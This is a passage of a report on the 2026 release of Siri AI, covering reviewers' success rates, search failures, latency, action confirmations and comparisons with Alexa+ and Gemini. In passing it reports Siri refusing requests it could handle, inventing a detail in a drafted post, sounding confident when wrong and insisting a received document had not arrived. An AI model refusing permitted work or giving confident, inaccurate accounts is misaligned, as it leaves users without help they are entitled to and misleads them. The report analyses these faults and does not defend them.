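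Mistakes matter more when a command sends a photo. If each voice command saves 20 seconds, a thousand of them save about five and a half hours, but many people would not think that was worth it if one of the thousand sent a private photo to their boss. Errors also add up across users. Even with a 99.9% success rate, if a million people each sent ten messages a day and one in a thousand went to the wrong person, there would be 10,000 misdirected messages a day.

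Undo makes mistakes easier to fix but doesn't make them less frequent. Apple's *Explore new advances in App Intents* (2025) introduced a way for developers to make an action reversible. In its example, a user deletes a collection of travel destinations with a typed Siri command and then restores it by swiping left with three fingers. The app keeps Siri's actions in the same undo history as ordinary taps, so the user can reverse them in the right order. Apple also shows an app that offers to archive the collection instead of deleting it.

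Siri can't always fully undo an action that affects someone else. Messaging apps that work with Siri AI have to offer an unsend action, but Jamie may already have seen or saved the photo. Siri also has to undo the right step. If the user says "undo that" after the photo request, Siri could remove the filter from the user's copy without unsending the message.

Most of the risk comes when Siri sends the photo, because the search changes nothing and the user can undo the filter if the app supports it. A draft showing the photo and Jamie's full name would let the user catch most of these mistakes before Siri sends anything, but someone using AirPods can't see the draft.

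After a deletion, the user often has less to check. One of Apple's sample phrases is "Get rid of the three most recent photos." If the user has forgotten about a screenshot taken a minute ago, Siri can follow the request exactly and delete a photo the user wanted to keep. "Delete yoga" could mean this week's class or every class from now on, and Apple's calendar action has an optional parameter for specifying which. If Siri wrongly deletes the whole series and the app has no undo, the user may not notice until the following week.

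## How the released Siri and rival assistants performed

Most published tests of Siri AI are informal accounts by reviewers and enthusiasts who tried it on their own devices, with their own mail and messages. In *Siri Successes and Failures*, for example, the podcaster podfeet (2026) reported that by October 2026 Siri AI could find a year-old email in a second or two, but took five to ten seconds to act on a request to open the garage door.

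In June and July, testers were using early betas of iOS 27, and Apple still had two or three months to fix the problems they found. From 14 September, they were testing the public release, though Apple still labelled Siri AI a beta.

### How often Siri got it right

MacLennan (2026), in *Comms With Siri AI & Apple Intelligence*, gives the most detailed score for the released version. He ran 33 tests on 21 September, using an iPhone 16 Pro and a MacBook Pro. Four were opening questions to Siri itself, and 29 were tasks from his communications work, such as finding a document or moving a meeting. He tried each once unless he noted otherwise. Claude compared his notes with his definitions of success and failure, and he checked and scored every test himself.

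| Result | What it meant | Tests |
|---|---|---|
| Worked first time | Siri did the job and left him nothing to correct | 16 |
| Worked partly | Siri did some of the job, needed a nudge or got a detail wrong | 11 |
| Failed | Siri gave a wrong answer or refused | 6 |

This scoring is strict. Siri fully succeeded in 48% of the tests but was at least some help in 82%, and a more generous reviewer could have reported the second figure. The sample is also small. Even if MacLennan's requests were typical of what people ask, 33 tests, each run once, would fit a true success rate anywhere from about a third to two-thirds. He also ran them all himself with one set of accounts, on a phone that isn't on Apple's list of phones for its larger on-device model.

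Siri did best at proofreading. It corrected the two errors MacLennan had deliberately put in a paragraph and left the one British spelling unchanged. It did worse at working out who had said what. When he asked what he needed to do after an email exchange, Siri interpreted his message as if he were its recipient and gave him her tasks, including one to "let Michael know". Mail's summary of the same six-message thread covered only his last reply. On the Mac, Siri summarised the visible page of a 21-page document as if it were the whole document.

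Siri also invented a detail when MacLennan asked it for a LinkedIn post about Siri AI in his usual style. The draft had him standing alongside the team that announced it, but he doesn't work for Apple. He could easily catch that mistake, but he wrote that Siri generally sounded confident when it failed, and a user has little reason to check an email summary that sounds confident.

The technology writer David Pogue got better results in a larger trial, in which he put 125 requests to the released Siri. In *A Day in the Life of Siri AI* (Pogue, 2026), he called Siri "so much better than you think". In Six Colors' *David Pogue tests Siri AI* (2026), Jason Snell described the results as including "some surprising successes and a few failures". Snell thought the failures showed that Apple needed to connect Siri to more apps, including Health. *Here are 100+ things Siri AI can do on your iPhone*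 (Christoffel, 2026) treated the same requests as a guide to what Siri can now do.

"A few failures" isn't a count, so the two trials can't be compared directly, but practice may explain part of the difference. Pogue had used the beta all summer, while MacLennan had used Siri AI for less than a week. A beta tester for Gizmodo's *Apple F\*cking Did It* needed about two weeks to learn what Siri could and couldn't do, and after a month could not imagine using a phone without it. People who learn which requests work stop making the others, so their success rate rises even if the software stays the same.

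Viticci's opinion also improved between the beta and the release. He wrote in September that Siri AI had not impressed him at first but was now "a breath of fresh air in the AI landscape". He still could not see it replacing ChatGPT for anything beyond simple factual questions.

### Errors and silence

Viticci's complaints in July were more basic. In MacStories' *Siri AI and Apple’s Trickle-Up Strategy*, he wrote that after a month with the beta, Siri still very often replied "Uh oh, something went wrong" without saying what. Sometimes a spoken question failed but worked when he typed it a few seconds later. The errors seemed more common when Siri took longer to respond, and he suspected that Apple's larger server model was the cause.

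Gurman reported in February that Siri had trouble with complex requests that need longer processing, but simple questions could fail in the same way. In Apple Developer Forums' *Siri AI broken* (2026), one user repeatedly got an error message after asking for the date of the next Friday the 13th. Another had seen the same error since the first beta. If such an easy question fails every time on some phones but not on others, the difficulty of the request can't be the whole explanation. A fault in the account, the network connection or the software that contacts the server would fit better.

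Other beta testers found that Siri understood them well. In a test described in Techlicious' *Is the New Siri Really Better*, the user turned on a 7:30 alarm and asked what other alarms were set around that time. Siri named two, at 7:33 and 7:36, and turned them on when the user asked it to turn "those" on as well, which required it to keep track of the earlier exchange. The review *The New Siri AI* found Apple's dictation still a bit behind, but the language model able to understand most requests.

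After the release, some requests got no answer. In *4 Of The Biggest Problems I Have With Siri AI*, Persaud (2026) wrote in November that she would open Siri, see its indicator, ask her question and hear nothing. This didn't happen every time, but it happened often enough for her to call it a trend.

A user can learn even less from silence than from an error message. Siri may have kept listening because it didn't detect that she had finished speaking. The transcript may have been empty, or a server may have failed to reply in time. The transcript in the Siri app could help to separate these causes. If her full question appears there without an answer, the fault came after Siri transcribed it.

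When Persaud spoke to her Apple Watch, her iPhone often answered instead, sometimes from another room. The old Siri did this too, so the new language model didn't cause it.

### Cut-offs and requests sent to ChatGPT

The account closest to the February cutting-off bug is from podfeet, who opens the garage door by holding down the crown of an Apple Watch and speaking. With the new Siri, the watch often failed to register the command unless podfeet kept holding the crown for a full second after the last word.

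Releasing the crown may end the recording, and if the software processes sound slightly late, Siri could cut off the last word or two. Holding the crown longer would then give the software time to catch up. But the bug Gurman described affected people who spoke too quickly, while podfeet's problem depended on when the crown was released. The two faults might share a cause, such as a transcript that lags behind the speaker, or they might be unrelated.

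Reviews that don't mention cut-offs aren't evidence that Apple has fixed the bug. Most of these testers probably speak at an ordinary pace, and many typed their requests, so they may not have triggered the bug even if it was still there.

The ChatGPT complaint is easier to settle, because Siri AI now sends a request to ChatGPT only when the user asks. But Siri sometimes refuses requests that it can handle. It usually sent podfeet's messages through the Telegram app, but sometimes replied that it could not "send a Telegram", and podfeet wondered whether it had taken this to mean a Western Union telegram.

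That joke may be close to the truth. A language model that interprets "a Telegram" as a paper message will find no suitable tool and politely decline. If it interprets the word as the name of an app, it has a suitable tool. The interpretation could vary from one run to the next.

### Searching personal data

MacLennan got his worst results with personal-data search, the feature Gurman thought most likely to be late. Only one of his six searches for his own material passed cleanly.

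He had waited for Siri to finish preparing before he tested it. After installing iOS 27 on 15 September, he had to join a waiting list. He had access by Thursday night, but the phone's settings showed the preparation of search and Siri at 5%, where it stayed for two days. It reached 100% on Sunday, and he began testing the next morning. He dropped a 34th test because it required the index to be incomplete. Beta testers had waited too. Engadget's *iOS 27 preview*, published in July, says that indexing can take several days and that Apple suggests keeping the phone plugged in for longer to speed it up.

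MacLennan asked Siri what a client contact had last asked him to do. Siri answered from a three-month-old meeting note and ignored three emails she had sent that month. On the Mac, with the same account, it found nothing. He then asked for a document he had received in another message on 10 September. Siri said the document hadn't arrived, and repeated this when he told it that it had.

Other people got fast, correct answers from the same released software:

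| Request | What Siri did | Tester |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the user had ever donated to an app called Blip | Found a thank-you email from July 2025 and a completed reminder | podfeet |
| When an order would be delivered | Gave the pickup date, time and shop, and linked to the order email | podfeet |
| A hotel loyalty number | Gave the number | Pogue |
| What an interviewer had done at CNN | Gave his job and dates from an email | Pogue |
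| The barbecue restaurant from the last trip to Austin | Worked it out from photos | Pogue |
| The dates and place of a coming holiday | Found both in email within seconds | Persaud |
| A photo of the user with Tim Cook | Said there was none | Pogue |

Persaud also tried a search that needed two sources. With the booking email for her holiday on the screen, she asked about the transfer from the airport. Siri found a group chat message in which a friend had confirmed that the transfer was free. This is very similar to what Apple promised in 2024.

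Most of the successful requests contain a distinctive name, such as Blip or CNN, and ask for a fact that is unlikely to have changed since someone wrote it down. MacLennan's question about his client was harder because the answer changes with every email she sends. To answer correctly, Siri has to find her messages, put them in order and recognise which contain requests. The models that Brown and colleagues tested were also weak on facts that change.

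This doesn't explain the missing document, which had a known sender and a fixed date. Perhaps the index had missed the email or its attachment, even though it showed 100%. Siri also failed to find a calendar event that MacLennan had created ten minutes earlier, so new items may take a while to become searchable.

One success in six is poor, but six searches are a small sample. If Siri got half of such searches right, a tester would see one success or none in six about 11% of the time, so bad luck could explain the result. If it got 72% right, as in the earlier worked example of search and reading errors, the chance would be under 1%. Either Siri's success rate on MacLennan's mail was below 72%, or his searches failed together for a shared reason, such as a fault in how his phone had indexed one account.

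Pogue's log shows the opposite bias. It covers 24 hours of travel, during which six of his seven requests that needed his own data worked. He chose the day because it was hectic and would show what Siri could do. Travel also suits Siri, since airlines, hotels and conferences send emails with clear names, dates and numbers. The photo search probably failed because he had never named Tim Cook in his photo library. When he asked for photos of himself at Apple Park instead, Siri found them.

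In the July beta, Siri reliably found recent messages for Viticci but not older ones. He wanted to know when his team had taken time off the previous summer, which an old newsletter in his mail had mentioned, but Siri found only a vague reference to a colleague's break. In podfeet's October test, the released version found mail more than a year old. That message was a thank-you note from Blip, which is much easier to find than a passing remark in a long newsletter, so the two tests don't show that the search improved.

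Some searches failed because Siri looked in the wrong place. In June, a participant in MacRumors Forums' *The Siri AI data sources testing and discovery thread* asked about their last workout, and Siri replied that it had found nothing in Calendar. The workout was presumably in the Health app. Snell's remark about Health suggests the gap remained in September.

The Engadget reviewer normally reads email in the Gmail app but had to use Apple's Mail app so that Siri could find delivery messages. Apple (2026) had said that personal context would extend to other companies' apps when their developers connected them to the phone's search. A user who doesn't know this may conclude that Siri can't find an email, when the app's developer hasn't connected the app to that search.

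### Commands inside apps

MacLennan asked Siri what it could do without checking with him. Siri said it would confirm before sending or changing anything, and it did so in the message and meeting tests that followed. When he asked it to text a contact that he was running late, it showed him the message and the service it would use, with WhatsApp and email as alternatives, and asked "Send it?" When moving a meeting, it identified the correct new day and time and asked before making the change.

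These confirmations don't help with errors that come earlier, such as the event Siri couldn't find. Pogue logged a command that went through more quickly. A waiter had just taken a photo of him and his wife, and with it on the screen, Pogue said, "Send this to Nicki." Siri sent it, and he doesn't mention a confirmation. The command tested only the last step of Gurman's example of finding, editing and sending a photo, and in its easiest form, because Pogue had already found the picture.

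Siri handled longer chains of actions poorly in the July beta. Viticci asked it to find his latest screenshot and frame it with a shortcut he had made. Siri picked the wrong screenshot and said it could not carry out the two actions in sequence. When he asked it to copy the screenshot instead, it asked him to confirm and then said it couldn't do that either.

Single actions were unreliable too, even in Apple's own apps. Siri returned an empty list when he asked for the notes in a folder, said it could not get songs from a playlist, and denied that a note contained a link when it did. But it created a note within seconds in the third-party app Drafts, whose developer had already adopted Apple's new system.

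Repeating one action seems easier for Siri than linking different ones. OODA Loop's *I tried Siri AI, and so far it actually works*, which reproduces the start of a June test, reports that Siri could add a whole list of football matches or school theme days to a calendar from an email or a badly formatted flyer. Every item on the list needs the same action, and no step depends on the result of the previous one.

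The released version still refused some commands without an obvious reason. podfeet often asks Siri to set a reminder for when they get home. This usually works, but sometimes Siri says the iPhone must be unlocked first, even though podfeet is wearing an unlocked watch. Apple may treat some of these requests as riskier than others, but podfeet couldn't find the pattern.

Developers still had difficulties with the later updates. One reported in Apple Developer Forums' *Apple Intelligence* that Siri never called any of the actions in a small test app built for a beta of macOS 27.3. The developer was using Siri in French in France, which may matter because Apple launched Siri AI in English only. Another developer asked Apple to let Siri chain actions that give a spoken or written reply when used alone. If Siri can't do this, a reply such as "Filter applied" might prevent the next step from running.

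### How fast it was

None of these testers used a stopwatch on a fixed set of requests, but several estimated how long they had waited.

| Task | Version | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying a ship from a photo | July beta | About 5 seconds |
| Finding the Blip donation | Released | 1 to 2 seconds |
| Pausing audio | Released | Several seconds |
| Sending a command to the garage door | Released | 5 to 10 seconds |

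Viticci estimated that the same question would have taken him 20 to 30 seconds with ChatGPT, including the time to take the picture, open the app and upload the image. Siri saved him time mainly because he could start it from the camera.

Siri had trouble with complex requests in February, but the released version is slow at some simple ones. It searches years of mail in a second or two, yet takes several seconds to pause a podcast. In *Siri A.I. Is the Real Deal*, Heer (2026) found the new Siri otherwise very capable and made this delay his one main complaint. He thought pausing had been at least a little faster before, though he wasn't sure. Similarly, podfeet remembered the garage door previously starting to open within a few seconds.

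The redesign offers a likely explanation, if even a command like "pause" now goes through the language model. With the illustrative figures used earlier for the parts of a wait, a one-step command that needs no search takes 2.4 seconds:

0.7 + (0.4 + 0.8 + 0.2) + 0.3 = 2.4

A delay of two or three seconds could be normal for this design. The garage door command takes longer, perhaps because the request has to travel from the watch to the phone, possibly to a server, and then to the equipment in the house. Apple could shorten these delays by handling a few common commands without the language model, but this would bring back some of the old division between two systems.

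### Fixes, and what became of the February bugs

Apple fixed some faults during the beta period. Siri began to work with Viticci's Reminders app in the third beta, though it still listed some tasks twice. After the release, podfeet reported that opening an old conversation in the Siri app on a Mac could also open windows from unrelated apps, and a friend could reproduce the bug. By 30 October, on macOS 27.2, the bug no longer occurred.

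This is the clearest case of a later fix, and it could be confirmed because podfeet knew exactly how to trigger the bug. Nobody outside Apple can confirm fixes for the February faults, because Gurman's sources didn't publish the failed requests, the recordings of people Siri cut off, or the number of attempts. The test versions were never public either, so a reviewer can't compare an old build with a new one.

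Siri AI also differs from those versions in too many ways for a user to tell what Apple did about the code that cut people off. Apple may have corrected it, replaced it, or left it alone while changes elsewhere made the fault rarer, and users would see an improvement in all three cases.

A tester who speaks quickly would need to make 59 requests in a row without a cut-off to be 95% confident that Siri now cuts off fewer than one in twenty such requests. MacLennan's 33 tests, most of them single attempts at different jobs, could not establish this, and he didn't design them to. Apple could easily establish it by playing the recordings that failed in February to the current software.

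### Amazon and Google had similar trouble

Amazon took about as long to rebuild its voice assistant, Alexa, as Apple took to rebuild Siri. Amazon showed a version based on a large language model in September 2023 and began letting customers try the finished product, Alexa+, in March 2025. It opened Alexa+ to everyone in the United States in February 2026, the month of Bloomberg's report on Siri and about 29 months after the first demonstration. The comparable figure for Siri is 27 months.

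In January 2025 Rohit Prasad, who led Amazon's work on advanced AI, told the Financial Times that Amazon still had to solve problems with response speed, reliability and invented answers, and that the rate of invented answers had to be "close to zero". Speed and reliability were also the main complaints about Siri a year later. Wisconsin School of Business' *Siri's Growing Pains* quotes a 2025 CNBC report that all consumer voice assistants had given wrong answers and had trouble automating tasks.

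Google moved more gradually. It first offered Gemini on Android phones in early 2024 as an optional replacement for its older Assistant. In March 2025 it announced that Gemini would replace Assistant on most phones by the end of the year, and said it had added features that users had asked for, including music playback and timers. Assistant had handled both for years, so Gemini had the same problem that Heer and podfeet noticed in Siri AI, where a more capable assistant is at first worse at the simple tasks people use most. In October 2025 Google began offering early access to Gemini on its home speakers and displays, and in December it extended the phone transition into 2026.

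By November 2026, Persaud still preferred Gemini to Siri in some respects. When she had a Pixel phone and a Pixel watch nearby, Gemini was better at detecting which one she was talking to, and it rarely failed to respond. Bhutani (2026) tried an early beta of Siri AI in June and thought it finally delivered on Apple's promise, though it wasn't perfect (*I spent 48 hours comparing Siri AI to Gemini*). Neither comparison gives success rates, and the reviewers tested different versions of Siri almost five months apart.

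### Which problems were Apple's own

Apple, Amazon and Google all had problems with slow answers, wrong answers and unreliable actions, so Apple's privacy rules and management can't be the main cause. Amazon and Google also had old code to deal with, because they too were replacing assistants that millions of people used every day for timers, music and lights. Apple lost time through its own decision to attach a language model to the old Siri before starting again. Like Apple, Amazon demonstrated its new assistant long before it was ready for release.

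Privacy is a more plausible cause of the weakness in personal search. Viticci gave his question about the summer break to ChatGPT Work, OpenAI's tool for longer tasks, which found the dates and listed the weeks his team had taken off. But ChatGPT Work took a minute and used a stronger model. A fair test of Apple's privacy rules would use the same model and search time for both assistants and vary only where the data was kept.

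Siri's missing connection to Health could also be due to caution about sensitive data, or Apple may just as easily have put other apps first. Apple makes Health, so it can't be waiting for another company's developers.

Two of the problems seem more clearly Apple's. One is the confusion between the watch and the phone, which predates the new Siri and which Persaud found Gemini handles better. The other is a design choice. Viticci noted that ChatGPT and Gemini show the user when they need more time, while Siri AI gives no sign of whether it is working on a hard request or has stopped. Apple could change that without a better model or access to anyone's data.
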